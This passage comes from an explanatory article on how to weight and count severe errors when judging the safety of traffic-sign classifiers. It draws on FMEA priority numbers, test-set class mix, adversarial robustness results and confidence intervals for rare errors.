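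The order of all five also stays the same for any weight above 7.5, the highest break-even point between them. A safety team that is sure a severe error is at least ten times as bad as a minor one therefore doesn't need to decide between 10 and 100. The choice of weight affects the order only if the team's estimates span a break-even point, as a range of 3 to 20 would.

Small counts make the break-even weight unreliable. If simple soft voting had made 15 severe errors instead of 14, the break-even weight would have been exactly 10 instead of 6.7. A similar shift happened when Gao and colleagues split the test images again for their 2025 paper. On the new evaluation half, EfficientNetB0 made 16 severe and 25 minor errors, and simple soft voting made 15 and 52. The break-even weight rose to 27, so at a weight of 10 EfficientNetB0 was now ahead, with 185 points against 202 (lower is better).

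### The same dispute in engineering

Engineers have argued for decades about multiplying ranks, mostly over the risk priority number (RPN), the product of FMEA's ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". One complaint is that the method treats ranks as quantities, and another is that the effect of a small change in one rating depends on the other two. Raising severity from 9 to 10 adds 1 to the RPN if the other ratings are both 1, but 100 if they are both 10.

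Wheeler counts only 120 different priority numbers among the 1,000 possible combinations of three ratings from 1 to 10. As many as 24 combinations share the same number, so ties like the earlier one between a misread Stop sign and a nuisance are hard to avoid.

Wheeler proposes sorting failures by severity, then by occurrence, then by detection, instead of multiplying the ratings. He writes the three ratings side by side as a code and puts the highest codes at the top. A reader of his column pointed out that code 811 would rank above code 799, although the first failure hardly ever happens and is easy to catch, while the second is very common, almost impossible to catch and only slightly less severe.

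For classifiers, the same approach would mean comparing severe errors first and looking at minor ones only to break a tie. This avoids multiplying by weights, but it still depends on a judgment about how bad severe errors are, because it is equivalent to giving them an enormous weight. It produces the same order as the last column of the table above.

The car industry also moved towards putting severity first when its American and German associations replaced the priority number in their joint handbook with what AIAG (2019), the American association, calls "Action Priority". The associations' main aim was to merge two sets of rules. Suppliers had used different rating tables for European and North American carmakers, which sometimes caused confusion, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper on the new handbook.

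The new tables give each combination of ratings a priority of high, medium or low. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares two failures that both have a priority number of 120:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (threat to life or limb) | 6 | 2 (very likely to be caught) | 120 | High |
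| 2 (almost unnoticeable) | 6 | 10 (unlikely to be caught) | 120 | Low |

The tables put the most emphasis on severity and the least on detection. The team must act on a high priority or document why the existing measures are enough. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings to see whether the change would reduce engineers' workload. Compared with acting on every priority number of 100 or more, acting on both high and medium priorities made no difference to the number of actions, while acting only on high priorities reduced it.

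SAE International, an engineering society, publishes its own FMEA standard. An earlier edition had already played down the use of a fixed threshold for the priority number. *J1739* (2021) then introduced Action Priority, but Barsalou notes that it still lets engineers use the older priority number instead.

A related criticism concerns risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine a frequency category and a severity category into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observes that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He also analyses their mathematics, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) credits him with proving that they can do worse than random choice.

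The danger of misrating events is greatest when the most severe are also the rarest. Suppose a grid rates both "rare and severe" and "frequent and minor" as medium. An event with a probability of 0.9% and a harm of 1,000 would get the same rating as one with a probability of 2% and a harm of 10, although its expected harm is 45 times as large. Good classifiers also tend to make severe errors least often. EfficientNetB0, for example, made 17 severe errors, 27 minor ones and 74 at level 0.

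The risk score R avoids part of this criticism because its probabilities are measured frequencies, which are on a ratio scale, and it never sorts them into broad categories. The criticism still applies to the severity weight, which starts as a rank that someone then chooses a number for. An Action Priority table wouldn't solve this, because although it can show which confusion to fix first, it can't add up 1,806 confusions to show which of two classifiers is safer.

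### Why not avoid weights altogether?

Any choice between two classifiers implies severity weights, even if nobody sets them explicitly. An engineer who picks EfficientNetB0 over simple soft voting because it has the lower risk is assuming that a severe error is less than 6.7 times as bad as a minor one. An engineer who chooses by accuracy is weighting all errors equally, as Ferrer's analysis of expected cost showed.

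Stating the weights at least lets other people object to them. Gao and colleagues' matrix wrongly assigns level 0 to a Stop sign read as "Go straight", and readers can challenge that only because the full matrix was published. A company that chose its classifier by "engineering judgement" might have made the same mistake without leaving anything to check.

This argument supports publishing the weights, but it doesn't show that any particular set is right. A number such as 97.92% can make a rough judgement look like a measurement. The argument also doesn't settle whether severe errors should be averaged with minor ones at all, since a safety team could instead set a strict limit on severe errors.

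### Better ways to choose the weights

One option is to base the weights on real harm. A reader of Wheeler's column suggested replacing the severity rank with the failure's cost in dollars, then multiplying it by the probabilities of occurrence and non-detection to get an expected cost. He conceded that exact figures are much harder to get in practice than in theory, and proposed using optimistic, likely and pessimistic estimates where they aren't available. Brennan's 2017 thesis, *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, judging by its title, seems to take a similar approach.

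In an invented example, a car that misreads a Stop sign as a speed limit of 80 crashes in 1 of every 100 such errors, at an average cost of €200,000 in injuries and damage. A car that misreads a limit of 80 as 50 crashes in 1 of every 1,000, at an average cost of €20,000. The expected costs are €2,000 and €20 per error, so the first error should weigh 100 times as much as the second. The crash rates would be hard to estimate, but a team could rank the five systems in the table even if it knew only that the ratio was between 10 and 1,000.

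Where there is no such data, people have to judge the weights themselves, and it helps to ask them for ratios. The answer to "How many needless slowdowns would you accept to prevent one missed Stop sign?" can go straight into the formula, whereas severity ratings from 1 to 10 only rank the errors. The raters should answer independently before they discuss the cases, so that the spread of their answers shows how uncertain the weight is.

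Several people could each assign the levels in the matrix and report how well they agree. The plain percentage of matching cells would be misleading because severe confusions are rare. Suppose two raters each put 104 of the 1,806 confusions at level 2, as in the German matrix, with no confusion chosen by both. They would still agree on whether a confusion is severe in 1,598 cells, or 88%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example it would be about −0.06.

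Medicine has examples of both expert weights and rough rules. In the PhysioNet Challenge, a competition in analysing medical signals, cardiologists helped to set the weights for confusing one heart diagnosis with another. In contrast, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, assign weights automatically by searching for keywords. Their system decides when a language model that answers medical questions should defer to a human, and they evaluate it on exam questions sorted into 13 overlapping categories:

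| Weight | Categories |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | Medication, diagnosis, treatment, high-severity cases |
| 2.5 | Prognosis, rare conditions |
| 2.0 | Laboratory values, many numbers, ambiguous symptoms, missing evidence, contradictory evidence |
| 1.5 | Many negations |
| 1.0 | Routine questions |

A question that contains the words "most likely" counts as a diagnosis question and gets a weight of 3.0, even if it asks for harmless textbook knowledge. All wrong answers to the same question also get the same weight, so recommending a slightly low dose would count as much as recommending a lethal one.

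Hossain and colleagues call their categories heuristic and "not ground-truth clinical labels". Their rules are easy to reproduce, unlike a panel's opinions, but that doesn't show that the weights are correct. They report that their severity-weighted score correlates strongly (about 0.88) with the rate of harmful overconfident errors, which they define as confident wrong answers in categories with a weight of at least 2.5. The same weights help define both measures, so the correlation can't show whether the weights match real harm to patients.

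Anyone reporting a risk score can show how the results change over a plausible range of weights, as in the table of five systems, no matter who set the weights. They can do the same for disputed levels, for example by recalculating the score with "Stop read as Go straight" at levels 0, 1 and 2.

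## Do error rates from a test set hold in use?

The risk score combines severity weights with joint error probabilities, which engineers measure on a particular set of images. On the road, signs appear in different proportions and often in worse light, so the actual risk can be higher or lower than the test result, even if everyone agrees on the weights.

### The class mix belongs to the test set

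Splitting each joint error probability into a class share and a conditional error rate gives

$$R = \sum_{i} P_i \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}\,S_{ij}$$

where, as before, $P_i$ is the class share, $q_{ij}$ the conditional error rate and $S_{ij}$ the severity weight. Ferrer points out that the shares and the error rates don't have to come from the same data. An engineer can measure the error rates on the test images as they are, then insert the class shares expected in use.

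This can change which model is safer in the toy test set. Model A is the first classifier from the toy example. Model B is a new one that never misreads a Stop sign but reads a 30 as an 80 more often. The weights are again 10, 10 and 1.

| Error | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as 80 | 10 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| 30 read as 80 | 10 | 4 of 400 (1%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
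| 80 read as 30 | 1 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

Both models collect 70 points on the 1,000 images, so both have an R of 0.07. Now suppose that the car will drive in a town centre where 30% of the signs are Stop signs, 60% are 30s and 10% are 80s. For model A,

$$R = 0.30\times0.02\times10 + 0.60\times0.01\times10 + 0.10\times0.02\times1 = 0.122$$

The same calculation for both models and several class mixes gives:

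| Stop / 30 / 80 | R of model A | R of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 40% / 50% (test set) | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 30% / 60% / 10% (town centre) | 0.122 | 0.092 |
| 5% / 60% / 35% (outskirts) | 0.077 | 0.097 |
| Equal thirds | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Model B is safer in the town centre and model A is safer on the outskirts, although neither model has changed. Model A has the higher risk wherever the car meets more than one Stop sign for every four 30 signs. The models tie on the test set because it has exactly one Stop sign for every four 30 signs.

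A team that doesn't know where the car will drive could compare the models' worst scores. Across the two driving areas, model B's worst score is 0.097, compared with 0.122 for model A. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists deliberate pessimism among the practical ways safety assessments deal with uncertainty.

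The equal shares in the last row of the table are also an assumption about traffic, and here they strongly favour model B. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) draws the same distinction for medical classifiers, sorting performance measures by whether they keep the test set's class mix, weight the classes equally or adjust to a chosen mix, such as the proportion of patients who have the disease.

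The correction also works directly on the error counts. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, derive it for classifiers with two classes. They multiply the weight of each test item by the ratio of its class's share in use to its share in the test set. In the town centre, each error on a Stop sign would count 3 times (30%/10%), on a 30 sign 1.5 times, and on an 80 sign 0.2 times. Model A then gets 60 + 60 + 2 = 122 points per 1,000 images, as before. This avoids deleting images of common signs or duplicating images of rare ones.

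Without Gao and colleagues' confusion matrices, readers can't work out how their networks would score in a town centre.

### What one image stands for

GTSRB's class mix depends on where the collectors drove and how they filtered the recordings. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded in March, October and November 2010 and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. Filtering left 51,840 images, 30 for each of 1,728 signs, so it removed more than a quarter of the original signs.

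One of the filters removed every sign with fewer than 30 images, including some that had appeared in only about five frames. The camera took 25 frames per second, so a sign had to be in view for at least 1.2 seconds to be kept. A car at 100 km/h travels about 33 metres in that time. The benchmark therefore probably underrepresents signs that come into view late or that cars pass at speed, and these may be among the hardest to read in time.

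The remaining classes differ widely in size. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying Traffic and Road Signs* (2023) reports more than 2,500 images in some classes and fewer than 500 in others. PyImageSearch's programming tutorial *Traffic Sign Classification with Keras and Deep Learning* reports that the most common sign, the limit of 50, is about ten times as common as the rarest, the limit of 20. With equal weights, the same conditional error rate therefore adds about ten times as much to R for a 50 as for a 20. Yet Gao and colleagues use a limit of 20 read as 70 as their example of a frequent, dangerous misreading. That error would matter far more in a residential area full of 20 limits than its share of the benchmark suggests.

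The rarest classes also have only around two signs each in the test set, because the minimum is nine signs per class and the test set holds about a quarter of the images. Sixty pictures of two signs are weak evidence of how well a classifier recognizes that class in general.

Unlike the benchmark, a car sees a sign in many frames and can combine them before it acts. Suppose a classifier misreads 60 images of Stop signs. If the images come from two signs, each misread in all 30 of its frames, the car gets both signs wrong. If they come from 60 different signs, each misread in a single frame, a car that takes the most common answer across frames gets all 60 right. R is the same in both cases. AlexNet's 45 severe errors could come from about three signs misread in every frame or from 45 signs misread once each.

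Treating frames as separate signs can also make error rates look too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying Traffic and Road Signs* merged GTSRB's training and test images, then split them again with 70% for training. The paper describes balancing the classes, but not keeping the images of each sign together. If it didn't, a typical test image would have about 20 other pictures of the same physical sign in the training set, an advantage the classifier would not have when a car meets a sign for the first time.

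Safety targets usually use a different unit. In the diagram of acceptable risk that Delseny and colleagues adapt from aviation guidance, failure rates are per hour of flight or driving. To convert a rate per image into a rate per hour, an engineer needs to know how many signs the car passes per hour. Stallkamp and colleagues labelled 2,416 signs in about ten hours of video, or roughly 240 per hour. Weighted soft voting made 11 severe errors on 6,315 images, a rate of 0.17%. If that rate held on those roads, a car using this system would make a severe error about every two and a half hours, despite the system's safety score of 97.92%. How many of these errors would cause harm depends on what the car does next.

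### When the error rates themselves change

Reweighting corrects the class mix but keeps the conditional error rates measured on the test set. Delseny and colleagues expect performance in operation to differ from performance on a dataset, probably by a lot, because real life is more varied. They explain that the average loss on a dataset is a good estimate of the true average if the items are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. GTSRB's images are not independent, because there are 30 of each sign, and they come from daytime video, so their distribution differs from what a car that also drives at night would see.

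Accuracy can drop a lot even without deliberate interference. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on GTSRB was 99.9% accurate on GTSRB but only 77.1% accurate on CATERED, another traffic sign dataset. CATERED's images seem to be harder in general, since a classifier trained on CATERED reached only 86.1% there. A different class mix could hardly explain the drop. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of GTSRB must classify even its worst class correctly most of the time, so CATERED would have to consist almost entirely of that class for the mix to explain it.

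These figures are accuracies, so they don't show what happened to the severe errors, but a comparison by Gao and colleagues does. They slightly altered every image in a new evaluation half of GTSRB to make the networks fail, using two attack methods at two perturbation sizes (limits on how much an image may change). The table shows the results for the smaller size, with R calculated from the printed error counts.

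| Network | Attack | Accuracy (%) | Severe | Minor | R | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 94.28 | 33 | 154 | 0.077 | 92.88 |
| AlexNet | Weaker | 92.95 | 52 | 196 | 0.113 | 89.82 |
| AlexNet | Stronger | 46.90 | 539 | 2,053 | 1.179 | 45.90 |
| VGG16 | None | 97.34 | 20 | 72 | 0.043 | 95.87 |
| VGG16 | Weaker | 96.50 | 29 | 94 | 0.061 | 94.27 |
| VGG16 | Stronger | 56.77 | 195 | 1,522 | 0.550 | 64.52 |
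| EfficientNetB0 | None | 98.16 | 16 | 25 | 0.029 | 97.15 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Weaker | 97.32 | 22 | 45 | 0.042 | 95.97 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Stronger | 55.47 | 118 | 1,497 | 0.424 | 70.23 |

Under the stronger attack, EfficientNetB0's safety score falls from 97.15% to 70.23%, and its R becomes more than 14 times as high. The altered images show the same signs in the same proportions, so the entire increase in R comes from the conditional error rates. An engineer with only the clean results and the correct class mix would still have calculated an R of 0.029.

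Multiplying the clean result by a safety factor wouldn't have captured the change either, because different types of error grew at different rates. EfficientNetB0's severe errors increased about sevenfold and its minor errors sixtyfold. Minor errors made up 14% of its R before the attack and 56% after. VGG16 also overtook EfficientNetB0 in accuracy, but VGG16's R remained higher because it made 77 more severe errors.

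An attack is a worst case because the attacker tailors the change to each image so that the network is likely to fail. Gao and colleagues attacked every image. Rain, dirt and low sun also degrade images, but they aren't designed to make the network fail. The R of 0.424 is therefore not an estimate for ordinary driving, nor is 0.029 an estimate for driving under attack.

### Weighting each condition by its likelihood

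To get from these extremes to a figure for ordinary use, an engineer has to know how often each condition occurs. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), from the company Neurocat and Volkswagen, base their method on these frequencies in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*. They argue that a measure based on the worst possible alteration of each image is suitable when someone is attacking the system, but not for general risk assessment. A very damaging disturbance that almost never happens may need less attention than a moderately harmful one that happens regularly.

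They divide the expected use into scenarios, each of which combines a kind of image, such as city streets, with a kind of disturbance, such as fog. They then run the classifier on samples from each scenario, use a loss function to assign a damage to each answer, and take the average. They call the average for one scenario a key risk indicator. The overall risk is the weighted sum

$$R = \sum_{s} \alpha_s R_s \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_{s}\alpha_s = 1$$

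where $R_s$ is the risk in scenario $s$ and $\alpha_s$ is the weight of that scenario, such as its likelihood. The method stores the result for every image and disturbance. If the car moves to a foggier city, the team can change the weights without running the classifier again.

One of their examples is a car in a city with regular fog and rain, where there is a 0.1% chance that someone has altered a street sign to fool the classifier. Leaving out the weather and using EfficientNetB0's results for clean images and for the stronger attack gives

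$$R = 0.999\times0.0293 + 0.001\times0.4239 = 0.0297$$

This is only about 1% higher than the score without attacks. Attacked images would have to make up about 7% of the total to double R. The calculation assumes that attackers choose signs at random, though, and someone who wants to cause a crash would choose a Stop sign at a busy junction. Each scenario therefore needs its own class mix as well as its own error rates:

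$$R = \sum_{s}\alpha_s\sum_{i}P_{i|s}\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij|s}\,S_{ij}$$

The notation $|s$ means "in scenario $s$". The formula needs a lot of data because each scenario requires enough test images to measure its own error rates.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tested their method on 20 networks that sort the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. The networks differed in depth and in how the team had trained them. The disturbances came in four groups:

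- sensor problems, such as changes in brightness or contrast, shadows and rotations;
- random noise;
- artificial rain and fog;
- three kinds of attack.

Training on images with added noise and ordinary variations improved a network's robustness to both random noise and attacks about as much as training on attacked images did. Changing the loss function used in training helped considerably against attacks but hardly at all against the other disturbances, a difference that a single figure for all the groups would have hidden.

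The experiment did not measure risk in use. The loss was whether the disturbance changed the network's answer, so every change counted equally. The overall figure was a plain average of the indicators and did not use real likelihoods. A layer of artificial rain may also affect a network differently from real rain on a camera lens. Schwerdtner and colleagues acknowledge that each application still needs its own realistic loss functions and data distributions.

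Related research uses the operational profile, an idea from software engineering that gives the probability of every possible input in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) defines unreliability as the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong. It notes that ordinary test accuracy estimates this only if the test set represents the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) estimates the profile from data collected in operation. The measure in both papers treats all misclassifications alike, so a risk score would also need severity weights.

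Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine out of ten questions resembled the first set, its average would be 87.3%. If nine out of ten resembled the second, it would be 58.8%. These mixes were illustrative. Real ones are hard to measure because records of use are incomplete and important kinds of task may be rare in them. Carmakers have a similar problem. They can list the conditions in which a car may drive, but the list doesn't show how often each will occur and leaves out any that nobody foresaw.

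### Errors in the same cell can do different amounts of harm

A confusion matrix counts all errors in a cell equally, but misreading a Stop sign as an 80 speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty farm road than at a busy junction. When the harm from an error depends on the individual case, the same confusion matrix can correspond to different amounts of total harm, as Lombardo and colleagues explain.

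For example, suppose 90 of 100 Stop signs stand at quiet junctions, where misreading a sign does 2 units of harm, and 10 stand at busy junctions, where misreading a sign does 82. The average harm per misread sign is (90 × 2 + 10 × 82)/100 = 10, which matches the weight in the toy example. A classifier that misreads two of the signs gets 20 points. The actual harm is 4 units if both signs are at quiet junctions, 84 if one is at a busy junction, and 164 if both are.

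Lombardo and colleagues tested how much such differences in cost matter in two business problems, predicting which customers will leave and which borrowers will default. They generated samples of 200 customers with many combinations of class mix and cost ratio, and assigned predictions to customers at random. They ranked the outcomes by average costs and again by each customer's own cost. The two rankings agreed closely in almost all cases, even though individual costs often varied widely. When there are several errors, the expensive and cheap ones tend to cancel out.

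The agreement weakened when a few customers dominated the total, and became poor when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. Harm on the road could easily be that concentrated if most misread signs have no consequences and a few lead to deaths.

The assumption that predictions are random is also favourable. Real classifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of image than on others, and those kinds may be the dangerous ones. Vehicles are more likely to partly hide a sign at a busy junction, so a classifier might misread Stop signs more often where a misreading does the most harm. In that case, the differences wouldn't cancel out, and testing on more images wouldn't help.

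One solution is to split the class into two rows, "Stop at a quiet junction" and "Stop at a busy junction", each with its own weights. Another is to give each test image its own weight and add up the harm without a matrix. Both require knowing where each sign stood. The GTSRB annotations contain only the size of each image, the position of the sign within it and, for the training images, the class. The images are also cropped too closely to show the junction.

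## How should rare but severe errors be counted?

Good classifiers seldom make severe errors, so the errors that count most in R have the fewest examples in the test set. Weighted soft voting, the safest system on the German signs, gets 110 of its 134 points from 11 images. A count that small gives an unreliable estimate of how often the error happens. Even if engineers knew the rate exactly, averaging could hide it among many milder errors.

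### When a test finds no severe errors

Model B, one of the two toy models compared earlier, read all 100 Stop signs correctly, so the calculation for the town centre used an error rate of 0%. But 100 correct answers can't show that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ images right is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

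$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a test would find no severe errors less than one time in twenty, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound.

For model B the bound is 3%, which is higher than the 2% that model A actually scored on Stop signs. With an error rate of 3%, model B's R in the town centre would be 0.182 instead of 0.092, and model A, at 0.122, would look safer. (Model A's 2% is uncertain too.)

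The same thing happens with real networks on the Arabic signs. Latif, Alghazo and colleagues (2020), in *ArTS*, describe a dataset photographed in three neighbouring cities in eastern Saudi Arabia, with 10,878 test images. Gao and colleagues split the test images in half and evaluated on one half. They don't print its size, but 5,439 images would reproduce their published scores to within 0.01 percentage points. On these images VGG16 made no severe errors and 19 minor ones, so

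$$R = \frac{0\times10+19\times1}{5439} = 0.0035$$

Although the test found no severe errors for VGG16, the rule of three implies that their true rate could be as high as 3/5,439, or 0.055%. At a weight of 10, that rate would add 0.0055 to R, which is more than all the errors observed in the test contribute.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because the images aren't independent. The 10,878 test images are altered copies of only 518 photographs, 21 of each. A random split puts about ten copies of nearly every photograph in the evaluation half. If VGG16 gets all copies of a photograph right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to 518 trials. The bound then rises to 3/518, or 0.58%, and R could be as high as 0.061. An R of 0.061 gives a safety score of 94.2%, compared with the published 99.65%.

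Gao and colleagues also attacked the Arabic images, as they did the German ones. The table shows the stronger attack at its smaller size:

| System | Severe, clean | Minor, clean | Safety, clean (%) | Severe, attacked | Minor, attacked | Safety, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 23 | 48 | 95.13 | 69 | 479 | 82.33 |
| VGG16 | 0 | 19 | 99.65 | 26 | 238 | 91.60 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0 | 19 | 99.65 | 40 | 220 | 89.76 |
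| Majority voting | 0 | 12 | 99.78 | 43 | 202 | 89.58 |
| Weighted soft voting | 0 | 17 | 99.68 | 15 | 191 | 94.09 |

On clean images, four of the five systems made no severe errors, so their safety scores depend only on minor errors, and majority voting ranks first. Under attack, majority voting made almost three times as many severe errors as weighted soft voting. VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 have identical clean scores, but VGG16 made 26 severe errors under this attack and EfficientNetB0 made 40. Under the weaker attack at its larger size, VGG16 made 5 and EfficientNetB0 made 1.

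Although an attack isn't ordinary driving, these counts show that VGG16 can make severe errors, and that systems with a count of zero in the clean test can still differ greatly.

### How much small counts vary

When a test does find severe errors, their number depends partly on which images happened to be in it. For rare, independent errors, the count varies by roughly its own square root. A more exact calculation, based on the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, gives these 95% intervals for two systems on the German signs:

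| System | Severe errors found | 95% interval for the expected number | As a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted soft voting | 11 | 5.5 to 19.7 | 0.09% to 0.31% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 17 | 9.9 to 27.2 | 0.16% to 0.43% |

The intervals overlap over about half their length, so both systems could have a true rate of 0.2%, and the difference between 11 and 17 is not a clear lead.

Gao and colleagues' second random split of the German test images shows the same variation in practice. Each severe error counts for ten points and each minor error for one.

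| System | Severe, first split | Severe, second split | Points, first split | Points, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45 | 33 | 605 | 484 |
| VGG16 | 20 | 20 | 262 | 272 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 17 | 16 | 197 | 185 |
| Simple soft voting | 14 | 15 | 187 | 202 |
| Weighted soft voting, GPT-4o weights | 13 | 14 | 172 | 185 |
| Weighted soft voting | 11 | 14 | 134 | 168 |

AlexNet's accuracy rose only from 94.17% to 94.28%, and its minor errors fell only from 155 to 154, but it made 12 fewer severe errors and its R fell by a fifth. Weighted soft voting got worse. It still has the lowest total, but its lead over EfficientNetB0 shrank from 63 points to 17, and it no longer makes fewer severe errors than the version with GPT-4o's weights.

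Two random halves of the same test set share about half their images, so a completely new set of images would probably have changed the counts more.

### Comparing models on the same images

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally safe. The intervals above are calculated as if the two counts came from separate tests, but both systems were tested on the same 6,315 images. If the evaluation half happened to include many blurred or half-hidden signs, that would have raised both error counts, regardless of which system is better.

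A paired comparison removes it by ignoring the images on which both systems made a severe error. Only the images where exactly one of them did are informative. If the systems were equally prone to severe errors, each of these images would be as likely to count against one as against the other, like a coin toss. (This is the exact form of McNemar's test.)

The result depends on how many severe errors the two systems share, which Gao and colleagues don't report. With 17 severe errors for EfficientNetB0 and 11 for weighted soft voting, the possibilities include:

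| Shared severe errors | Only EfficientNetB0 | Only weighted soft voting | Chance of a gap at least this large if the systems are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 11 | 34% |
| 8 | 9 | 3 | 15% |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 3% |

Weighted soft voting made 11 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 17. This gap could easily be luck if the systems share none of these errors, but it is fairly good evidence of a real difference if all 11 are also among the 17. A large overlap is likely because EfficientNetB0 supplies more than half of the weight in the combined vote.

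The same idea works for R as a whole. For each image, an engineer subtracts the other system's severity weight from EfficientNetB0's, so an image that only EfficientNetB0 gets severely wrong counts as +10. The average of these differences is the difference in R, here 63/6,315, or 0.010, and the engineer can estimate its uncertainty from their spread.

Repeated pictures of the same sign also weaken this evidence. If the six images in the last row all show the same Stop sign, the comparison rests on only one sign. To account for this, an engineer could draw signs at random with replacement, keeping all images of each sign together, and recalculate the difference for thousands of draws. That requires knowing which images show the same sign, but the German test set doesn't include this information.

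### Putting an interval around R

An engineer can publish R with a range by treating the error rates in each row of the confusion matrix as unknown and working out which values are plausible. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of proportions that add up to 1. The engineer starts with a small imaginary count for every possible answer and adds the real counts from the test.

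The toy classifier's Stop row has 98 correct answers, none of "30" and 2 of "80". Starting with an imaginary count of 1 in each cell gives

$$(q_{\text{Stop}},\,q_{30},\,q_{80}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(98+1,\;0+1,\;2+1)$$

The expected value of each rate is its number divided by the total of 103, which gives 1.0% for "30" and 2.9% for "80". The rate for "30" is no longer zero, and its 95% upper bound is 2.9%, almost the same as the 3% that the rule of three gives for 100 images.

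If both misreadings have a weight of 10, the Stop row's contribution to R equals its total error rate, because Stop signs are 10% of the images and 0.10 × 10 = 1. The 95% interval for this rate under the Dirichlet distribution runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the row contributes between 0.011 and 0.084. The raw counts gave 0.02 for this row and 0.07 for the entire matrix, so the upper end for the row alone is higher than the original score. A computer can draw random values for every row from its Dirichlet distribution, calculate R each time and report the middle 95% of the results.

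The imaginary counts can inflate the error rate in a large matrix. With 43 kinds of sign, a count of 1 in every cell adds 42 imaginary errors to each row. For a rare sign with 60 test images and no mistakes, the expected error rate would be 42/103, or 41%. The engineer has to use much smaller counts or group the cells.

Since R depends only on the numbers of severe and minor errors, three groups are enough, namely severe, minor and everything else. Starting with half an imaginary image in each group gives:

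| System | R from the counts | 95% interval for R | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted soft voting | 0.021 | 0.013 to 0.034 | 96.7 to 98.7 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.031 | 0.021 to 0.047 | 95.5 to 98.0 |

Reporting the safety score to two decimal places, as 97.92%, is hard to justify when the interval is about two percentage points wide. Both intervals also assume independent images, so they understate the uncertainty.

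### Showing that an error is one in a million

To show with 95% confidence that a severe error happens less than once in a million images, a safety team needs about 3 million independent images without a single severe error, by the rule of three (3/0.000001). If one severe error occurs, the team needs about 4.7 million images. Delseny and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian detector that misses one pedestrian in a million test cases. The 95% upper bound for its true miss rate is 4.7 in a million, or about 1 in 210,000, assuming that the test cases resemble real streets.

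Correlated images make the task much harder. If each sign appears in $m$ images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on images of the same sign, then $n$ images are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 images per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 15.5, so 3 million images count as about 194,000. If the classifier always gets every image of a sign right or every one wrong, the correlation is 1 and the team needs 3 million different signs, or 90 million images. At the pace of Stallkamp and colleagues, about 240 signs per hour, the recording would take some 12,500 hours of driving without passing the same sign twice.

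Learning theory can also bound a network's true error rate from its errors on the training data, but this takes far more data than testing. Delseny and colleagues estimate that, for a network of realistic size, a bound within 0.00001 of the training error would take around $10^{15}$ training examples. An error-free test of 300,000 fresh images would support an error rate below 0.00001. The theorem needs more data because it has to cover every network that training might have produced, while the test covers only the finished one. A team loses the test's advantage if it keeps reusing the same images to choose between networks.

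As Delseny and colleagues explain, safety engineers usually estimate the rate of very rare failures indirectly, by measuring how often individual components fail and calculating how those failures could combine. For instance, if a sign classifier and a digital map each gave a dangerously wrong speed limit once in 1,000 cases, independently of each other, both would be wrong in the same case about once in a million. Testing each on a few thousand cases would be enough to check the two rates.

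This depends on the errors being independent, and the three sign networks show how badly that assumption can fail. A majority vote can only be wrong if at least two networks are wrong. If AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 had made their mistakes independently, that would have happened on about 19 of the 6,315 German images, but the majority vote was wrong on 134. Some signs are hard to read, and all three networks had learned from the same training images. Combining a classifier with a map is better than combining it with another network, although the map could be wrong where roadworks have temporary limits it doesn't yet include.

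### What disappears in the average

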